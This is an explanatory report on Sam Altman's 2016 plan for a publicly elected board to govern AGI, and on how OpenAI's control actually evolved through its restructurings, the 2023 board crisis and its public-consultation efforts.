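# Sam Altman's 2016 plans for governing AGI, and what became of them

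## What Altman told The New Yorker in 2016

Sam Altman is an American technology executive and investor who co-founded OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's long-term aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. In a New Yorker profile by Tad Friend, published in October 2016, Altman said that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Critics have continued to quote this remark because control over AGI could bring great power over other people's lives.

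The profile went online on 3 October and, according to the San Francisco news site SFist, appeared in the print issue of 10 October. *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle* (Lashinsky, 2016) gives its print title as "Adding a Zero" and its online title as "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny". Most of the profile's 13 pages concerned Y Combinator, the Californian programme Altman ran, which invests small sums in batches of start-ups. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), posted six days before the profile, lists Altman as president of Y Combinator and co-chairman of OpenAI.

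Altman became OpenAI's chief executive after 2016, though some later accounts, including the historian Jill Lepore's *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, say he already held the post that year. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, lists Christopher Clark as president and Altman only as a director. So the plan came from a co-chairman who could speak for OpenAI but had no formal power to bind it alone.

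OpenAI was a ten-month-old nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners with a claim on its profits, and any surplus has to go to its stated purpose. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, rules out shares and any "private gain". The nonprofit's board of directors controlled OpenAI.

The definition of AGI was less settled. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote of "human-level AI" and of machines matching people on nearly every intellectual task. Gruber (2023) quotes Friend as saying that one of OpenAI's goals was to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to convince people that it is human. Altman thought a true general AI should also create out of its own curiosity, perhaps by discovering a property of quantum physics or devising a new art form. AI could meet one of these standards years before the other, which matters if an elected board is supposed to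 be ready when AGI arrives.

### The plan and the reason for it

Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI planned to enable "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". His reason was that someone who was not "in on this" would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Gary Marcus quotes the remark in full in *Sam Altman, then and now*.

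That is a fairly old argument about consent. It does not depend on OpenAI's founders being foolish or greedy, because even if they decided well, people who had no part in choosing them would have to live with the results.

Friend also reported that Altman had been reading James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which drafted the United States Constitution. *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, an essay in The New Atlantis, quotes Friend as saying that Altman read them "for guidance in managing the transition", and adds that the transition was to global governance of AI. Lepore takes the reading to mean that Altman wanted to bring AI into the world democratically. Both are reasonable guesses, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify what the transition was.

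### What the plan left open

In two sentences, Altman stated the plan and his reason for it, but he did not explain how the board would work. The table compares his quoted words with the points that anyone drafting a charter for the board would have had to settle.

| Part of the plan | What Altman's words settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | "Wide swaths of the world", so far more people than OpenAI's staff or donors | Which countries, what voting age, how to check identity, whether every vote counts equally |
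| How candidates emerge | Voters elect "representatives" | Who may stand, who nominates them, whether seats go by country or by population |
| What the board may decide | "Governance" | Whether that covers OpenAI, AGI alone or all AI, and whether decisions bind anyone |
| Its rank against the nonprofit board | Nothing | Whether it could overrule, appoint or dismiss OpenAI's directors |
| Who can amend its rules | Nothing | Whether voters, the elected board or OpenAI's directors hold that power |
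| When it starts | OpenAI is "planning" it | Any date, or any level of AI ability that would set off the first election |

The largest gap in Altman's remark is what the board would govern, and later writers have filled it differently. The New Atlantis essay describes his proposal as a board "for AI". Lepore calls it a "world-governance board", which nobody ever set up, and compares the plan to a constitutional convention. Marcus compares the remark with the safety committee that OpenAI announced in May 2024, a comparison that makes sense only if the elected board was meant to oversee OpenAI.

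Marcus's reading has the better support. Altman said "we", and OpenAI could give away only its own power. A few months earlier, in a post whose four authors included Altman and Musk, OpenAI (2016) had written that it was working to "solidify our organization's governance structure" and would share its thoughts later that year. Altman's remark to Friend sounds like an early look at that work. But Madison is an unlikely model for the bylaws of a small research lab, and "what happens to me" is a worry about AGI whoever builds it. Altman may well have meant a board for OpenAI that would matter to the world because OpenAI expected to build AGI.

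OpenAI already had bylaws covering the board's authority and how the rules could be amended. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* dates them to January 2016, nine months before the profile. Under those bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors, set the size of the board at one to seven, and change the bylaws. The directors therefore elected the board themselves every year.

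The directors could have given an elected board real authority over OpenAI in two ways. They could have rewritten the bylaws to let outside voters or their representatives choose directors, and perhaps also the certificate of incorporation, which says that the corporation has no members. Alternatively, they could have kept their legal powers and promised to follow the elected board's decisions, though later directors could have dropped that promise. Governments might also have created a board by law or treaty, but then the plan would not have been OpenAI's to make. Nothing in Altman's remark points to one option over another. The difference is large, because voters could have dismissed Altman under the first option but only complained under the second.

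### Sharing the benefits

The quotations from the profile about how people would share in the gains from AI contain little detail and mostly concern Y Combinator. Its research arm was preparing a study of basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Altman (2016) had described the study that May in *Moving Forward on Basic Income*. Rough Type's *Silicon Valley has our backs* reproduces Friend's calculation that paying every American $24,000 a year would cost nearly $8 trillion, more than double what the federal government raised in taxes.

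Altman replied that people would need much less. If smart robots took labour costs to zero and fusion made electricity free, he said, transport, water and food would all become cheaper. He had most often heard that a family of four needed about $70,000 a year to be happy. In ten to twenty years, he estimated, it might need a tenth of that, not counting housing, with an error factor of two either way, which gives a range of $3,500 to $14,000.

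Altman's range lowers Friend's figure to between $875 and $3,500 a person, or very roughly $0.3 trillion to $1.2 trillion for the whole country, which federal taxes could have covered. But Altman's estimate assumes free labour and working fusion power, and it omits housing, the largest expense many families have. In the quoted passages, Altman did not say who would pay or whether the owners of the robots would owe anything. Lashinsky adds a remark that the money would be worth spending because it would free the "one person in a million who can create the next Apple".

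Altman is fairly clear about who would get the money (everyone, once robots do the work), and he gives a rough amount. But in the quoted lines he doesn't say where the money would come from, commit OpenAI's earnings to the public, or give the elected board a say over payments.

OpenAI's other statements from the period are broader but no more exact. In the June 2016 post, it said its mission was to build safe AI and ensure that the benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". That year it told the tax authorities that it planned no role in commercial products and would make its research freely available, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Giving away research was the obvious way for a nonprofit with nothing to sell to share the benefits of its work.

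In private, the founders had already begun to separate sharing the benefits of AI from sharing the research. Their emails appear in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong of court exhibits and OpenAI's own releases. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Altman and ran Tesla and SpaceX, answered "Yup". Two months later Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker saying that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". If OpenAI could keep the science private, those benefits had to be something else, such as products or money, and somebody had to decide who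 would get them.

### Five people, then the world?

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", to encourage its researchers to publish, and to share any patents. It wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills". The announcement did not propose elections. The reasoning seems to have been that if everyone has the technology, nobody needs a vote on how its makers use it.

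The announcement on OpenAI's website today says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied the announcement the day it was published, has "as is possible safely". Under that wording, somebody must judge what is safe to distribute, and the announcement gives the public no part in choosing who does.

Altman had already suggested who they might be. On 24 June 2015, before OpenAI had a name, he emailed Musk a plan for a lab to create "the first general AI". He proposed that its governance "start with 5 people": Musk, Altman himself, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

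The wording of the email is reliable. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and the compiler of the LessWrong collection checked each message against its source. Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* has the same text on governance, with three of the five names redacted. The Verge (2026), which lists the exchange as Exhibit 5 among the trial documents of 29 April 2026, gives all five names.

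The email is awkward for Altman when read next to the profile. It proposed that five founders of technology companies, chosen by one of them, decide the hard cases for everybody. Fifteen months later, Altman was voicing the anger an outsider would feel at such an arrangement. But the two don't contradict each other. Altman wrote "start" in the email and called the five a "governance board", so the "new" board of October 2016 could be the next stage.

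There is a decent case for going in that order. In June 2015 there was no lab to govern, and few people would have turned out to vote on one. The New Atlantis essay, though sceptical of Altman, adds that people deliberate badly about a technology they have not yet seen. It imagines a summit in 1712 on Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, attended by Queen Anne, Louis XIV and a sample of peasants, and doubts that any of them could have foreseen the industrial economy that followed. A vote on AGI in 2015 might have gone no better. But the essay concludes, more harshly, that Altman's project has a democratic half and an autocratic half and cannot keep both. Taking them in sequence is the natural answer, provided that the second stage comes.

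Nothing required OpenAI to begin a second stage in which its directors would share their power. Altman's plan in the email "to expand from there" referred to the research team of seven to ten, not the five governors. In a November 2015 email, since published by OpenAI (2024), he proposed a smaller board of himself, Musk and Sutskever. These three would choose two outsiders "by majority vote of the Board", and OpenAI would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws of January 2016 then gave the directors their powers with no expiry date and no event that would oblige them to share. The nearest thing to a second stage is on an undated early page about OpenAI's mission, where it expected "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private" when safety required it, without specifying who would run them.

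At the convention Altman was reading about, a small group drafted the Constitution, and a wider group then voted on it. State legislatures picked most of the delegates, who met behind closed doors, and voters in each state elected the conventions that considered the result. The delegates wrote this second step into the Constitution, which would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but the 2016 plan had no such clause.

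Lepore's history of the state constitutions raises a further difficulty over who should do the drafting. In 1778 the towns of Massachusetts rejected a constitution mainly because the legislature had written it. Two years earlier a Pennsylvania newspaper had argued that people who held office under an old constitution should not write the new one, since they would protect their own powers. By that reasoning, OpenAI's directors were the wrong people to design a board that could overrule them. But under the bylaws, only they could give a board that power, unless a new law was passed.

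## Who has controlled OpenAI instead of an elected board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The public has never had a vote on who directs either the nonprofit or the subsidiary.

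| Period | Form of the business | Who chose its directors | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | The sitting directors | The sitting directors |
| 2019–2025 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors, who controlled the company | The nonprofit's directors |
| Proposed in December 2024, never adopted | PBC free of the nonprofit | Presumably shareholders | Presumably shareholders |
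| Since October 2025 | PBC under the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's directors | The Foundation's directors |

### The founders' quarrel and the Charter

By the summer of 2017, less than a year after the New Yorker profile, OpenAI's leaders doubted that donations would pay for the computing power they needed and discussed starting a for-profit company. Their emails, in the LessWrong collection, are about how four founders should divide shares, board seats and the job of chief executive. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He wanted a board of about 12, or 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Members would need technical knowledge and good morals, and nearly all the sitting members would have to approve each new one.

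That September, Brockman and Sutskever objected that the terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. In 2016 Altman had imagined an outsider making the same complaint about control, but Brockman and Sutskever were co-founders and could refuse to sign. The talks collapsed, OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

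That April OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. It says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," as quoted in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act for somebody else's benefit, as a trustee does for a child. OpenAI also promised in the Charter not to enable uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". But the Charter gave humanity no way to choose or dismiss OpenAI's directors.

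OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and capped its investors' returns. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote where they had a conflict of interest. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion without getting a board seat. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that people who supply so much capital normally get some voice or oversight. The directors also kept the right to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. This power was valuable because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

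### "The board can fire me"

Altman came closest to repeating the 2016 plan on 22 June 2023, at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco. Asked whether the world should trust him, he answered "You shouldn't", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He said he had no shares with extra votes, and added: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He also said the board should, over time, be "democratized to all of humanity".

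The magazine's summary of the interview applies that idea to the control of large AI models in general, in "the near future". Altman's remark was about OpenAI's board and gave no date. In 2016 he had left open what the elected board would govern, but in 2023 he was talking about the directors who could dismiss him. He did not say how humanity would choose them.

That month, Altman offered other evidence that the structure would restrain him. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reported that he had chosen to own no equity in OpenAI to help keep most of the board independent of the company. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) reported that OpenAI would not go public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would oppose.

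Five months later, on Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then quit. The directors needed nobody's permission, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's removal a minute before the public did.

Confino reported that by Monday, more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, changed sides. Nadella offered jobs to anyone who left, and Microsoft supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's systems. Investors, who had no vote, were considering legal action against the directors, according to Fortune (2023).

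Altman was back within five days. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, kept a seat. Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. But Altman returned without a board seat and had to accept an independent review, as Axios' *Altman* noted. The following March the board added three directors and gave him back his seat, according to an announcement reprinted by the newsletter thezvi. The review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety.

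"It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord said of the board and Altman in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023). Altman disagreed two months after his return. "The board did that," he said in remarks reported by Fortune (2024), adding that it "did have all of the power there". The directors did have the legal power to dismiss him, but Ord is right about what mattered, because they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers.

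An elected board would have had the same problem. The public might have sympathized with it more, and staff might have hesitated longer before defying it, but 700 engineers and researchers could still have left for Microsoft. Even if carried out in full, the 2016 plan would have given voters a legal power that OpenAI's employees and main supplier could defeat within a week.

Altman conceded part of this in December 2023, when he told an audience that OpenAI had always said a few people should not control AGI and had "clearly got that wrong", according to TIME's *Sam Altman on OpenAI, Future Risks and Rewards, and Artificial General Intelligence*. He said people should not trust OpenAI unless it improved its governance. But he had discussed possible improvements with Axios shortly before, and one question under review then was whether the nonprofit should keep control at all.

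### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. In exchange, the nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as science and education. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise enough money.

Former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the nonprofit from giving up control of the company. They argued that control mattered more to its mission than any number of shares, because a rich foundation without control could pay for good works but could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous system. They also warned that the state officials who supervise charities would lose their power over the business.

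In May 2025, OpenAI gave way on the main point and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still did not accept its critics' legal arguments. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many of the arguments in a petition against the plan "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The claim is believable because both had legal authority over the charity.

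OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. According to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, while the Foundation holds this stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

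The attorneys general also obtained conditions on safety. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and meet California's officials regularly.

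These are substantial powers, but the Foundation's directors could give some of them away. Under California's memorandum, they decide whether to give up the Class N stock. They must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to the loss of their right to appoint directors. That would give him time to go to court, but he has no automatic veto. The memorandum also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and the company's board decides which of them are.

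### Two boards with mostly the same people

Another weakness is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. *Our structure*, OpenAI's page on the new arrangement, lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman. All of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". That is a fair aim for a business, but if the Foundation's job is to overrule the company when profit and mission conflict, the two boards should be at least partly separate.

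The OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that two heads of financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, were joining both its board and the company's. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to the Foundation's board alone. With the earlier eight, that makes eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also direct the company. Christiano became the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Delaware had required the Foundation to have a second within a year. Under California's version of the requirement, a "current" Foundation director must serve only there, which, read strictly, might mean someone already on the board in 2025.

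Critics doubt that such a board would ever overrule the company. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as people who "largely defer to Altman". Weissman's claim is a little too strong, since the nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in 2023. But their successors know that most of those directors then lost their seats.

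Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, gave a more mixed verdict in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). She thought the settlement protected the mission better than the earlier proposals, but said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said outsiders can't easily judge OpenAI's governance because the law requires the company to publish so little. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the safety committee can step in.

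### Who owns the shares

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

By late 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen from 26%, the figure many accounts still give, to about 22.5%. Microsoft's had fallen to about 23.3%, and everyone else held 54.2%. The cause appears to be dilution. When a company sells new shares to raise money, each existing holder owns a smaller part of a company that now has more cash. OpenAI raised a very large round in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. The two stakes shrank by nearly the same proportion, a little under 14%, as one would expect if neither the Foundation nor Microsoft had sold shares.

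Dilution reduces the Foundation's share of any future gains but not its control, because the power to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board. They regard this as a risk that investors should hear about. It is reassuring for anyone who wants the mission to come first, at least while the directors take the mission seriously.

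### The lawsuit and the share offering

Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit purpose for which he gave money, and in April 2026 he asked the court to reverse the new structure. He lost in May because the jury found that he had sued after the three-year legal deadline, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose. A victory for Musk would not have produced an elected board, since he wanted to restore the old nonprofit, whose directors chose one another.

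OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, so millions of people might eventually own part of the company, but under the present rules the Foundation would still appoint the directors. The same would apply if the US government took the 5% stake reported by Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed for an offering, and in September Altman said it would wait until 2027. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has asked the US markets regulator to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks in its governance. They also report that California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI.

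Altman presents this as an advantage. He defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" in a September 2026 interview, according to *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026). He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", such as slowing down AI development. He thought it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public because safety worries were so high. He had made much the same argument in June 2023, but at that time he also wanted humanity to take over the board eventually. In the reported parts of the 2026 interview, he relied on his own willingness to disappoint investors, which he called "not a hard decision". Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether he would do it until he faces that decision.

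### Was it a broken promise?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, thinks Altman went back on his word. In an update to an essay on OpenAI's "mistakes and broken promises", he compared Altman's 2016 remark with the safety committee of May 2024 and asked, "What happened to the wide swaths of the world?" The criticism was fair, because Altman himself sat on the new committee. He left it that September, which resolved the complaint that he was overseeing himself, but the world had no part in choosing his replacements.

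"Broken promise" is a bit strong for Altman's 2016 remark alone. He said OpenAI was "planning a way", gave no date and signed nothing, and start-ups drop plans all the time. That is a good defence against a charge of breach of contract. But people had more reason to expect OpenAI to follow through after he brought the idea back seven years later, as chief executive, and used it to explain why the public need not trust him personally. After his firing he again spoke of democratic control as something OpenAI had "always said" it wanted. He kept taking credit for the intention while OpenAI took no visible step towards an election.

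Another defence is that the research turned out to cost billions, more than any charity could raise. OpenAI did need the money, which explains why it offered investors a return but not why the public got no vote. Microsoft invested $13 billion without a board seat, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026 even though the Foundation appointed its directors. Investors who accept directors chosen by a charity might also have accepted a few chosen by voters. Elected directors would have been harder to predict, though, and investors had reason to worry about that after November 2023.

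The best argument that the public is already represented is that two elected attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, used their authority to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. Under Delaware law, the attorney general acts for a charity's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice identifies in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". No other outsiders have changed OpenAI's structure so much in the public's favour. But the voters who can remove them live in two states with about 40 million people, roughly half of one per cent of the world's population. Their job is to make OpenAI's directors follow the charity's stated purpose, and they can't replace directors just because the public would prefer different ones.

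There is no documented reason why OpenAI never had an elected board, only reasons for other decisions about its structure. OpenAI's leaders said they created the for-profit company in 2019, and tried to free it from the nonprofit's control in 2024, because they needed capital. They kept the nonprofit in charge in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general. When Altman discussed democratic control again in interviews, he did not explain why OpenAI had held no election.

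What follows is inference. A worldwide election would have been very hard to run, and competition with other AI companies gave OpenAI a reason to avoid slow decisions. Both probably mattered, but neither would have prevented a small trial, such as one elected seat. The most likely explanation is that only the directors could share their power, and nobody could make them do so. The directors gave way to staff, investors and Microsoft in 2023, and OpenAI gave way to two state officials in 2025. All of these could have seriously harmed OpenAI, unlike the people who were supposed to vote.

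## Other ways of giving the public a say

The public could have a say over OpenAI in at least three ways. People could choose its directors, as the 2016 plan seemed to promise. They could advise the company, which would still make the decisions. Or they could elect governments whose laws OpenAI has to obey. Altman's June 2023 remark about democratizing the board, which Fast Company Middle East reported, falls under the first way, like the 2016 plan. The main later proposals were for advice or government action, except the most recent, which doesn't clearly give the public a role.

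| Proposal | What say the public would have | Would it bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Governing document, March 2023 | Through governments | Only if OpenAI adopted it or a law required it |
| International inspection authority, May 2023 | Through governments | Yes, if governments created it |
| "Democratic inputs" grants, May 2023 | Advice on how models behave | No |
| US-led coalition, July 2024 | Through governments | Partly, through rules on exports and investment |
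| Nonprofit commission, April to July 2025 | Advice on the charity's work | No |
| Collective alignment survey, August 2025 | Advice on how models behave | No |
| US-led forum, mid-2026 | Through governments | Only if governments turned its standards into law |
| Limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | Unclear | Only if OpenAI chose to comply |

### Asking people how the models should behave

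In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a post about AI well beyond human ability in most fields. They wrote that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI ...", but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Three days later the nonprofit offered to fund the search for one. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) promised $100,000 to each of ten teams, which would each test a democratic process on at least 500 people. The suggested questions were about how AI models should behave, such as when an assistant should give medical advice. Under OpenAI's fairly demanding definition of a democratic process, a broadly representative group would deliberate and then "ultimately decide on an outcome". A footnote listed electing representatives as one possible method.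 But the outcome would not be binding, "at least for now", and OpenAI cared more about the quality of the processes than about the participants' answers.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked the winners. The winning teams' methods ranged from video discussions to a chatbot that turned people's views into "value cards" for others to review. One team, Collective Dialogues, asked Americans to write guidelines for AI assistants. Every guideline, including the one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This is some evidence against the fear that the public is too divided to write rules for AI.

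Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the result of a single vote might soon be out of date. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems, but it did not announce a change to any of its models' rules.

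The Model Spec, which is public, is the largest set of rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared it with the views of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without reading the Spec itself. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers by the Spec's rules, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

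The 80% figure is weaker evidence of agreement with the Spec than it appears. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledged that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training on what people like rather than from the Spec's rules.

OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final word, adopting some of the proposed changes, putting off others and setting the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported new guidelines on political content. The reviewers had a decent reason to keep a veto, because someone judging a single answer can't tell whether the rule behind it would allow large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not show participants its draft changes to check that it had understood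 their views. The public also had the least influence over the most consequential rules, those ranked highest in the Spec, because OpenAI was least likely to accept changes to them.

OpenAI picked the questions and could discard the answers, so the participants controlled nothing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is therefore too generous in describing this kind of feedback as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

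### The nonprofit commission

OpenAI's other consultation of 2025 was about its nonprofit. In April, while it still planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, OpenAI set up a commission of five advisers. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three governors of California, convened it, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta was a member. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* that OpenAI promised its board would use the advice to "shape the evolution of the nonprofit" before the end of the year, and notes how well the timing suited the restructuring.

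Over three months, the commissioners heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations through roundtables, community sessions and written requests for information. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) said those organisations represented over 7 million Americans, though few of them are likely to have known about it. Newsday reported that the commissioners toured Californian communities and avoided all contact with Altman to protect their independence.

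Many people said they felt uninformed about who was making the important choices. People often complained that companies consult the public after already making their decisions. One group in Southern California wanted OpenAI to help communities "meaningfully govern" how it distributes its resources.

The commissioners were more cautious, and none of their ten recommendations would have let the public elect a director. They wanted a nonprofit board whose highest loyalty was to the mission, guaranteed funding, continued oversight by the attorneys general and a record of how public input changed the institution's behaviour. They also proposed an independent public report card after a year, which would cover, among other things, whether "community governance existed as a structure with consequence".

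The recommendations did not bind OpenAI. In a short reply, its directors thanked the commission and said they remained committed to "listening, learning, and building in partnership", but they did not adopt any of the recommendations. The October 2025 settlement included some of what the commissioners had wanted, though the attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit.

### What Altman has asked of governments

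Altman has more often pointed to governments when people ask who should control AI. The New Atlantis quotes a March 2023 exchange in which Rebecca Jarvis of ABC asked him who should put guardrails on ChatGPT, and he answered, "Society should." He imagined representatives of major governments and "trusted international institutions" writing a "governing document" on what AI systems should do and what they should never touch. Developers such as OpenAI would follow it. This was the closest he came to the convention he had read about in Madison's notes, except that governments would send the delegates.

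Two months later, Altman told a US Senate committee that "society as a whole" and "governments as a whole" should create an "alignment data set" for giving AI human values. In the May 2023 post on superintelligence, he and his co-authors proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For AI projects above a certain threshold, it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the release of systems. Governments or companies might also limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. The authority would leave each country to decide what an AI may say, and smaller projects would need no licence or audit. None of the later proposals in the table would give governments as much power over OpenAI.

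Altman's emphasis shifted in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) describes a Washington Post article in which he presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states, and wrote, "There is no third option." He wanted a US-led coalition to protect its technology from theft, build far more data centres and power plants, and agree on rules for exports and foreign investment. The coalition would also need ways for the world to set norms for AI, and he suggested ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, as one example.

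The role proposed for governments changed from restraining AI companies in 2023 to mainly helping American ones stay ahead in 2024. In May 2023 the word "democratic" described how people would decide on the limits of AI, but by July 2024 it described the countries where the companies were based. OpenAI fits the later meaning because it is based in a democracy, although American voters don't choose what it builds.

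In April 2026, Altman returned to the question of who should govern AI, writing in *Our principles* that key decisions should be settled through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". In a mid-2026 Financial Times article, he wrote more bluntly that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes that line and reports that he proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI.

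The White House was already using some of this power to decide when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Altman had complained that the process wasn't quite "optimal". He could reasonably accept the government's authority and still dislike its procedure. For Americans, a forum would add a second, more distant layer of representation. Someone in Kenya would have no voice unless Kenya joined, and perhaps only a small one if it did.

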